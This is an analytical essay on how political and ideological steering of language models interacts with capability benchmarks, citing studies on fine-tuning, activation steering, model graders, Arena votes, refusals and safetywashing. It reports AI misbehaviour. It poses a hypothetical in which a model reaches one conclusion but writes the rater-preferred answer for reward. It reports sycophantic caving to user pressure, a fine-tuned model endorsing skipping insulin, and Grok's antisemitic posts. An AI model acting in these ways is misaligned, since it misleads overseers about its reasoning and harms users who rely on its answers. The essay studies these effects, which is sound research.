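The bigger difficulty is deciding whether the model has succeeded. Most effects that would distinguish one theory of quantum gravity from another are far too small for today's experiments to detect. Until someone finds a way to measure them, physicists would have to judge the model's theory by its consistency, its elegance and how well it fits ideas they already trust. String theorists and their rivals might disagree, and a model could do well by appealing to whichever school the judges belonged to.

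Mathematics avoids this problem because a computer can check a proof. AI has already made important discoveries there. GPT-5.6 Sol contributed work on the cycle double cover conjecture, and Levent Alpöge used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. These results are strong evidence of reasoning, since the models could not have memorised them. But people had already formulated both problems precisely, whereas Einstein had to work out what was wrong with an accepted theory before he could replace it. OpenAI also found that Sol was better at discovery than at learning a simple game, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

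### Subjects without an agreed answer

An Einstein test for economics is much harder to imagine. Suppose a developer trained a model on everything published before 1936 and it independently arrived at the main argument of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, that an economy can remain stuck with high unemployment unless the government intervenes. Economists would disagree about whether this was a great discovery or an influential mistake, so the examiners would have to take a side before they could grade it.

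ARC-AGI-3 leaves out everything that people dispute. Universal intelligence includes disputed matters in principle, since a simulated parliament counts as an environment, but a realistic parliament would need such a long program that its individual weight in the score would be practically zero. Both methods exclude ideology well, which is partly why they reveal little about how a system reasons when the facts are uncertain, the key words are ambiguous and the people involved want different things.

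General ability probably carries over from mazes to politics to some extent, but there is reason to doubt how far. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that current models reason best where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and where answers are exactly right or wrong, so that training could reward the right ones. Political questions often don't have such answers. A developer may also have trained a model to avoid certain conclusions that would never come up in a maze.

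The party's model from the earlier steel tariff example could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still answer that manufacturers will hire new staff when it is told to suppose that they won't. To test how well it reasons about tariffs, an evaluator has to ask it about tariffs, including what would follow if the party were wrong.

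## How models are steered towards an ideology, and what happens to their abilities

The party in the steel tariff example could have made its model loyal by choosing which texts it learned from, training it on approved answers, rewarding it for answers that party members liked, giving it standing instructions, or altering its internal activity while it ran. These methods act on different parts of a system, so they may affect its abilities differently. A model that has never processed an argument for free trade may be unable to produce one, while a model instructed to avoid the subject can probably give the argument once someone deletes the instruction.

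### Methods of steering

*Data selection* happens before pre-training, when a developer chooses sources and filters out documents. If the developer removed every account of a famine, the model would have little to go on when asked how many people had died, and rewording the question would not recover the figure. Selection can also tilt a model unintentionally. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) suggests, without testing it, that many models lean left partly because the news, academic writing and social media in their training data do, especially in English.

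*Fine-tuning* needs far less text, sometimes only a few dozen sample answers. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of each answer more likely. The model uses the same numbers for every subject, so training on answers about tax can change what it writes about prisons.

In *preference training*, raters compare two answers to the same question. Developers often fit a second model, called a reward model, to the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, such that

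P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 70% of raters prefer an answer that sides with striking train drivers, that answer scores about 0.85 higher than its rival. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers. Because the pro-strike answer always scores higher, the model may end up giving it far more than 70% of the time. Gurgurov and colleagues summarise *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) as finding that models with only pre-training leaned conservative on American opinion questions, while preference-trained models had shifted left.

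*Standing instructions* take even less effort and don't change the model's internal numbers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer a political questionnaire as various invented people. When they added right-wing authoritarian cues to the descriptions of these people, all seven models moved in that direction. Left-libertarian cues had less consistent effects, and three of the four smallest models moved right on economics.

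Researchers can also change a model's *internal activity*. Gurgurov and colleagues did this to LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, by altering its *attention heads*, the components that control how much each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to find out which heads responded differently to the two ideologies. The activity of the best head was enough to classify 90% of the texts correctly. The researchers picked the 256 most responsive heads, a quarter of the total, and computed each head's average activity for liberal texts and for conservative ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. While the model answered questions, they changed each head's output as follows:

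new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here σ adjusts for how much the head's activity normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. Reversing v pushes the model the other way.

One study measured the effect of steering with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The model's English answers shifted as intended for all 11 wordings of the request. Steering directions derived from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

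The intervention did produce more unusable answers outside English. At one setting, steering the model in a liberal direction raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, while steering it in a conservative direction raised the average in Romanian from 2.9 to 25.6. Almost all English answers remained usable. The researchers didn't test the steered model on mathematics or reasoning, so nobody knows whether it had lost an ability or only become less willing to choose an option.

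### Government rules and the Grok case

China has the most direct rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They also ban content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), adds numerical limits. Developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions on China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply just by making its model refuse all political questions.

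The United States has taken a different approach, at least on paper. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not regulate models that companies sell to other buyers.

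The order also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a particularly dangerous ideology. It counts suppressing facts about race or sex as DEI, and gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. That is a fair complaint about accuracy. But the order also counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Systemic racism raises questions that are partly factual, such as whether a police force stops Black drivers more often than their driving justifies. A cautious vendor might try to keep its model neutral by training it to avoid the subject, but this would also steer the model.

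Later documents dropped the explicit reference to DEI. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies may ask vendors for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, including tests that use paired prompts on political topics. They may also ask about changes made to satisfy any government other than the US federal government. That last request would not cover changes made to satisfy the order itself, though the other disclosures might reveal them. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves.

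A contract clause that the GSA proposed in June 2026 would forbid contractors to intentionally embed ideological judgements through training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts (standing instructions) or the reference documents that a model consults, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. The June draft drops that qualifier, as Jenner & Block note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

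Companies steer their models without any government telling them to. In June 2025 Elon Musk complained that Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, was parroting the established media. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said the update was separate from the underlying language model. If so, Grok had the same knowledge of history and skill at algebra as the day before, and its posts were a poor measure of its intelligence because they reflected the instructions.

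### Opposed ideologies and the same mathematics score

The most useful experiment on whether giving a model a new ideology reduces its abilities comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They took 200 economics questions and prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. The right-leaning answers, for example, favoured free markets and fiscal restraint. All the answers kept to economics, used dry academic prose and were factually defensible. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

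To see how far the training spread, they questioned each copy on ten other subjects, including health, education and criminal justice. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question,

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

On criminal justice, the right-trained model shifted by −0.32 and the left-trained model by +0.20. On health and medicine, the shifts were −0.17 and +0.23. Preferences about food and holidays also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

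A language model used as a grader may have its own political bias, so the researchers wrote 159 questions that a simple program could mark. Each question had one left-leaning and one right-leaning option. The left-trained model chose the left-leaning option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the right-trained model 23%.

When the researchers asked open questions about what the models thought of various social groups, the right-trained model gave extreme answers in 28% of cases and the original GPT-4.1 gave none. When they asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that real redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. This is weaker evidence of extremism, because the prompt asked for an extreme argument.

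A business could cause such a shift by accident. Graham and colleagues trained one model on just 50 answers about workplace matters such as hiring and performance reviews, written in the style of a consultant who explains individual problems in structural terms. On average, it moved 90% as far to the left as the model trained on left-wing economics.

Fine-tuning did more than a prompt with the same material. The researchers put five of the training answers into the original model's instructions and told it to answer similarly. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift. On criminal justice, the left-leaning examples moved the model about as far as left-wing training did, but the right-leaning examples moved it 0.11 to the left, while right-wing training moved it 0.31 to the right. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will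 push a model, but it would have predicted the wrong direction for right-wing training on criminal justice.

The effect was smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google. Its right-trained version moved 0.04 to the right and its left-trained version 0.09 to the left, but the balanced version moved 0.06 to the right, further than the right-trained one. On the two-option questions, the three versions fell in the expected order. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training data also weakened the effect in GPT-4.1. The left-trained model kept about half its shift, and the right-trained model lost nearly all of its shift.

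All this time, scores on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K barely changed, with one exception.

| Training data | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 94.6% |
| Right-leaning economics | 94.1% |
| Left-leaning economics | 94.5% |
| Balanced economics | 94.8% |
| Right-coded musical taste | 95.5% |
| Left-coded musical taste | 93.6% |
| Workplace advice | 94.9% |
| Accurate food safety in a mystical "wellness" tone | 94.5% |
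| Supplement marketing, selective but not false | 95.5% |
| False food-safety claims | 78.4% |

The two economics models are 0.4 points apart on GSM8K, or about five problems if the researchers used all 1,319 in the test set. Two models can evidently give opposed answers about prisons and be about equally good at school arithmetic. These scores don't support the claim that a model with right-wing or left-wing views must be stupid.

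The result doesn't show that every ability survived. GPT-4.1 already solved nearly 95% of the problems, so a loss that affected only harder reasoning might not show up. The problems were also unrelated to the subject of the training. The right-trained model might have become worse at recognising when a minimum wage would help, and the left-trained model worse at recognising when one would do harm, without either scoring lower on these problems. Graham and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models that don't reason at length before answering, and heavier training could do more damage.

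Training on false food-safety claims lowered the model's arithmetic score by 16.2 points, or more than 200 problems on the full test. Two similar datasets did not lower the score. One had the same mystical tone but accurate content, and the other was one-sided marketing that never stated a falsehood. This suggests that the falsehoods caused the drop, but the model trained on them also changed its behaviour more than any other food model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of false content from the effect of a very large shift. For example, that model endorsed a user's decision to skip insulin because blocked chakras supposedly cause type 1 diabetes.

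It is also unclear whether the model became worse at arithmetic or learned a habit of giving wrong answers. Someone could check by instructing it to answer as a careful mathematics teacher. If its score recovered, that would show it had kept the ability.

Most doctrines combine values with factual claims, so both results matter for political steering. If a party trains a model to prefer equality to growth, the training resembles the economics experiment. Training the model to deny that a famine happened is closer to the food experiment, and the economics models' good scores are much weaker evidence that this would leave the model unharmed.

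### Larger models and libertarian-left answers

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested seven unsteered models in 14 languages. The models came from three families, and in each family the larger versions generally gave more left-wing and libertarian answers. The Aya Expanse model with 8 billion parameters gave answers scattered around the centre of the political compass, while the 32-billion version's answers in nearly every language fell in a tight libertarian-left cluster.

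If larger models lean further left, that doesn't show that intelligence leads to left-leaning views, though people who share those views may like to think so. Size is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and a larger model is also better at reproducing patterns in its training text. If that text leans left, the larger model will too. A larger model trained mostly on conservative text might just as easily be more conservative than a smaller one.

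The pattern also varied by language. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers were either harder to shift left or moved towards the centre or the authoritarian right. If greater intelligence led to particular political conclusions, a model would probably reach them in both English and Turkish. However, the models may be less capable in Turkish, so the language results don't settle the matter on their own.

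The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence, because Graham and colleagues changed the models' views directly instead of comparing models that differed in many ways. The views moved a long way in both directions while the mathematics scores stayed the same. Bernardelle and colleagues' results also suggest that larger models can express a wider range of political views, rather than settling on one ideology. Their models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered between 14% and 35% of the political compass when they played different people, and the largest models covered up to 49%. All the largest models also moved in the intended direction, whether the cues were right-authoritarian or left-libertarian.

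Ability could still have some influence on a model's political lean. Some political statements depend on facts, and a model that knows more of the research may give answers closer to the expert consensus. Gurgurov and colleagues mention this as another possible source of the lean. To isolate it, researchers would have to train small and large models on collections of text with different politics, then see whether the large models converged on similar political answers.

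### DeepSeek and later Chinese models

Chinese models are a natural place to test whether political steering damages reasoning about politics. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The best American model also beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

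The two findings may be unrelated. The capability gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where party doctrine rarely comes up, and differences in computing power or training methods could explain it just as well as ideological steering. The evaluator, CAISI, also had an interest in the result. It is part of NIST, which belongs to the US commerce department, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". CAISI did not publish a matching count of how often the models repeated misleading American government narratives.

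Two versions of DeepSeek's R1 model allow a closer comparison. In a later evaluation, CAISI described the updated version, R1-0528, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which means that the original R1 was less censored. The update also raised R1's score from 58.3% to 73.3% on one set of competition mathematics problems and from 72.6% to 81.3% on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek had changed other things as well, so the model might have improved even more without the political training.

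That evaluation mainly covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. When CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. Kimi scored 93.1% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, higher than GPT-5 (91.8%) and every other model in the comparison.

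The gap between languages suggests that much of the censorship reflects propensity rather than a lack of knowledge. The same weights produced both sets of answers, so a model that gives a fuller account in English probably has at least some of the information it leaves out in Chinese. This inference isn't certain, because a model can learn a fact from English texts and fail to retrieve it in Chinese. In either case, the person asking in Chinese gets a less complete answer.

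CAISI's more recent evaluations don't help settle the question. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American models and reported scores of 96% or 97% on three mathematics benchmarks, but no score for political narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards, but not political narratives. The capability benchmarks in all these evaluations cover subjects such as programming, science and mathematics. None tests whether a model can weigh conflicting accounts of a massacre or work out the consequences of a failed policy. The evaluations therefore show that some Chinese models repeat party claims and are good at mathematics, but not whether they reason worse about the subjects their developers have censored.

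In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reported indirect evidence from a study by CTGT, an American AI company. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model described evidence of "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and found that the censorship did not carry over to the new model.

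So a developer can apparently copy useful skills from a censored model without copying its politics. But the new model may have got its information about the camps from its own earlier training, and if so, we can't tell from its answer what information DeepSeek's model contains. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells custom models to firms that worry about inherited censorship, though it says those products don't use Chinese models.

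### An expected answer in training

Outsiders usually have to guess whether a model that gives an approved answer could have found a different one. Suppose a model in training works out that manufacturers would keep the savings from cheaper steel as profit, but raters prefer the answer that manufacturers would hire new staff. If the developer rewards only the final answer, the model can get the reward by concluding that manufacturers would keep the savings but writing that they would hire. This training does not penalise the reasoning, so the model may well keep its ability to reason correctly.

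An examiner who sees only the final answer could mistake the party's position for the model's best economic judgement. The model's written reasoning might reveal the difference, if the developer has kept it and it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

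## How agreement with a group's values enters capability scores

Evaluators usually leave the marking of a model's answers to an answer key, another language model or a crowd of voters, and they set a rule for scoring questions the model declines to answer. Each of these can make the score depend on whether the model shares somebody's values, the dependence that the weight *b* represented in the earlier equation.

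### Answer keys

*M3KE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tests the knowledge of Chinese language models with 20,477 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. Its 71 subjects range from primary-school arithmetic to surgery and dance. Six are political or moral: Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, moral cultivation, current affairs, and politics at two levels of secondary school. C-Eval, a similar benchmark with 52 subjects, also includes Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought and moral cultivation.

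These six subjects have a limited effect on the overall M3KE score, which averages four broad groups of subjects. All six are among the 21 subjects in the social sciences group. If subjects count equally within that group, the six could change the overall score by at most about 7 points, even if every mark in them depended on the model's politics.

Most of those marks probably don't, because an exam on Marxism can test knowledge of Marxism. The American model GPT-3.5 scored 53.8% in the social sciences, its best group, while the best Chinese model in the comparison scored 36.7%. GPT-3.5 was presumably not the more committed Marxist. (The group also includes law and psychology, so this is only a hint.)

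The wording of a question determines whether it tests knowledge or assent. "According to Marx, what creates the value of a commodity?" has a correct answer, which people can give whether or not they agree with Marx. If the question leaves out "according to Marx" and the answer key still requires "labour", it becomes a value-dependent item. A student sitting a Marxism exam can guess whose answer the examiner wants, but a model may not be able to, because the standard M3KE instruction asks for the correct option without naming the subject. Liu and colleagues also tested the models with five worked examples from the same subject, which would make the expected outlook easier to infer.

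In the "moral scenarios" section of MMLU, an American benchmark with 57 subjects, each item describes two actions and explicitly asks which are clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. A model can apply those standards correctly without agreeing with them, so the item tests knowledge of American opinion. Knowing the moral standards of Lagos equally well would earn a model no credit. Knowledge of American opinion is reasonable to test, but it's a slightly odd part of a score that people often read as general knowledge.

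*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese moral test with 30,388 items, based mainly on a television programme about ordinary people's moral dilemmas. Five principles determine the answers: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. An action that violates any of them counts as wrong, and each item has exactly one correct option. In one illustration, a courier delivering a meal sees someone drowning. Jumping in will make the meal late, but it violates none of the five principles, so it counts as acceptable.

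Most people would agree about the courier, but they might disagree about a daughter who takes a job abroad against her father's wishes. A model that put her freedom above filial piety could lose the mark. Yu and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of moral alignment, so a low score is not misleading in itself, but it would be if someone averaged it with mathematics scores and reported the result as a measure of intelligence.

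One remedy is to delete the troublesome questions. *Xiezhi* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chinese benchmark of 249,587 questions, along with two smaller sets that exclude some "sensitive" questions, such as those on military science, and deeply China-centred ones. The smaller sets allow a fairer comparison of Chinese and foreign models. But the China-centred questions included completing ancient poems, which tests a real skill and has little to do with politics. Deletion also prevents testers from finding out whether a model reasons badly about sensitive subjects.

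Labelling questions by whether they depend on culture avoids that loss. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models on 250 questions that did and 250 that didn't, all from a multilingual version of MMLU. Such labels let anyone score the two sets separately and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### Model graders

Developers can't mark an essay with an answer key, so they often use a second language model as the grader. It can recognise a good answer in unfamiliar words, but its marks may also depend on things that should not affect them.

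Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the supposed author of a text affects how language models rate it. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 statements on each of 24 contentious topics, making 4,800 in all. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The researchers named no author in one condition, and in the others attributed the text to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

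The largest changes came when a statement conflicted with the official position or usual practice of its supposed author's country. The text in each row of the table is the same in both conditions.

| Statement | Grader | Author: "a person" | Author's nationality given |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Taiwan's sovereignty | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| For Ukraine in the war | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
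| For a free press | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| For universal public healthcare | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

Germani and Spitale chose these examples because they were striking, and the average effects were smaller. Across all topics, attributing a statement to someone from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points compared with naming no author. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. DeepSeek's explanations suggest that it was rating whether a Chinese person ought to hold the view.

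The models rated agreement, not quality, so a grader with a detailed marking scheme might be less affected. Still, a developer who asks a model to mark political essays should at least remove the writers' names. When the researchers removed the names, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of grader and writer.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop the grader's own opinions from affecting the mark. DeepSeek's average agreement with anonymous statements about Taiwan was 91.7% for those it had written itself and 56.3% for those written by Grok 2. Agreement among several graders doesn't prove they are neutral either. Germani and Spitale take the high agreement between American, Chinese and French models as evidence that these models don't simply repeat their countries' ideologies. That may be right, but graders trained on similar text could also share a bias, and adding more of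 them would then make the marks more consistent without removing it.

A marking scheme can also be designed to favour a particular outlook. *ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models defend Chinese values in 2,895 scenarios with misleading premises. Experts wrote reference answers that had to take a firm stance. A Chinese model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, then wrote a marking scheme for each question, usually giving the most weight to the core value, and marked the tested models' answers. Two other Chinese models re-marked 15% of the questions for six of the tested models and ranked those six in the same order.

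Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with 86.8 out of 100, while Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 35.1 and China's own DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 34.2. Yang and colleagues don't present this order as a ranking of intelligence or of loyalty to the developer's home country, and it would make little sense as either.

Even pleasant-sounding criteria can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour flattery (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). They trained a small model with marking schemes that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that badly chosen criteria can increase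 inappropriate agreement but doesn't establish that typical criteria do.

An alternative is to mark the quality of the argument and accept a range of conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025) was designed to do this for moral reasoning. It compared the scores of 14 models with the priority each model gave to 16 kinds of value, such as privacy, and found no significant correlation. This is encouraging, but with only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant.

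### Human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, has no answer key at all. A user types a question, two anonymous models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B,

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

When users vote between two models' answers, a lead of 100 rating points means winning about 64% of the time. Users can ask anything, which makes the test hard to memorise, but the rating doesn't record why they voted as they did. For example, a man might say it was fine to read his flatmate's diary because she had left it on the table. If one model agrees and the other points out that she still expected privacy, he may well vote for the one that agrees.

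Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often this happens in Arena votes and two other collections of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user, after checking that its judgements matched people's about 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable reply won than lost, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
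|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claim | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The effect in the Arena is fairly small. If two models were otherwise equal, and one was the more agreeable whenever they differed, a gap of 8.6 points would give it about 54.3% of votes, or a lead of roughly 30 rating points. The lead would be smaller on a full leaderboard, since many questions contain no claim to agree with. Some of the preference is also reasonable, because a model should agree with a user who is right.

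The 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims is more worrying, because in those cases voters favoured agreement with users who were wrong. But in this study a language model classified the claims as invalid, so the figure partly depends on that model's moral standards.

Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* because they kept the underlying model the same. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the TruthfulQA test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

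| Instructions | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None added | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree with the user | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The instructions hardly affected what the model knew, but they greatly affected whether it stood by its answers. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of the model. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They were also least satisfied with the accuracy-first version and trusted it less than the version with no added instructions.

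However, neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. The accuracy-first version may also have lost points for its tone, since its instructions changed how the model disagreed as well as how often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which users did rate sycophantic models' replies as higher quality and were more willing to use those models again.

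Choosing the voters differently may reduce the problem. Voters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study how values differ, showed almost no overall preference for agreement. But Community Alignment also used different conversations and instructions from the Arena, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the choice of voters.

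### Refusals

Suppose a developer has told a model not to discuss a certain famine, and 20 of the 100 questions in a history test are about it. The model declines those 20 and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its score is 72% if the tester counts refusals as wrong answers and 90% if the tester leaves them out.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 72 ÷ 100 | 72% |
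| Leave them out | 72 ÷ 80 | 90% |
| Ask again and get 15 more right | 87 ÷ 100 | 87% |

Counting refusals as wrong can mark a model down on questions it could have answered correctly. A model that follows China's technical standard on forbidden questions would lose marks this way on any foreign benchmark that asks similar questions. Leaving refusals out can inflate scores instead, because a model that declines hard questions is graded only on the easier ones. Yang and colleagues left out of ABench any refusals that remained after up to five attempts, which did little harm because no model had more than 51 invalid results out of 2,895.

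In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), a grader sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The researchers then repeated the refused questions with instructions that required an answer. If a model answered correctly the second time, it evidently already had the knowledge. If it refused again, the researchers counted the answer as wrong, because they didn't expect refusals at that stage. This method works for factual questions that a model declines out of uncertainty. It would work less well for the question about the famine, which a model could keep refusing however much it knew.

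Testers can also report a range of scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of whether AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. It calculates every model's score twice, counting all unusable outputs first as successes and then as failures. Only 38.7% of one model's outputs were usable, so its two scores must differ by 61 points. In the history example, the range would be 72% to 92%. This is less tidy than a single score, but testers don't have to guess what the model would have said about the famine.

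*RefusalBench* (2025) reports separately how often a model answers correctly and how often it refuses questions it could have answered. A reader can then see that the history model is knowledgeable but restricted.

### The safetywashing study

The four routes above can make agreement look like ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated the opposite mistake, in which developers present greater ability as better values. They asked whether benchmarks of ethics, honesty and other safety properties mostly measured general capability.

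They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then found the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is

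capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and each w is its weight in that combination. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. It ranged from −7.56 for a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to 4.85 for one of Mistral's larger models.

Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each of the other benchmarks. They oriented every benchmark so that a higher score meant better behaviour.

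| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks typically did with each other. By contrast, the more capable models did worse on sycophancy, as they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

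Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities. They also warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation each time. Their main concern is that a company could train a larger model, watch its ETHICS score rise, and announce an advance in safety when the model had only become better at answering questions. They call this *safetywashing*. A company could also do the reverse, training a model to give approved moral answers and then announcing an advance in intelligence.

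### Later evidence on values and capability

Later studies support the link between moral judgement and capability, but the link depends on what researchers measure. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers with human preferences in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Models with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were about 21% closer to the human answers. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially among smaller models.

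*XL-SafetyBench* found a correlation of 0.84 between cultural sensitivity and accuracy on general knowledge questions across 10 models and 10 languages. Some of that correlation came from strong models doing well at both, and from all the models doing better in some languages than in others. When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation fell to 0.23. Average knowledge scores were 3 points lower in German than in English, but cultural sensitivity was about 18 points lower. Knowing more facts in a language evidently did little by itself to make a model more culturally sensitive in that language.

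Wang and colleagues found that a test's correlation with capability can depend on the statistic used to score it. R-Judge asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on the safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used accuracy on the safe records alone. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, before they expanded the sample to 20. Ren and colleagues used a larger sample of 26 models, but their percentages could still change with a different set of models.

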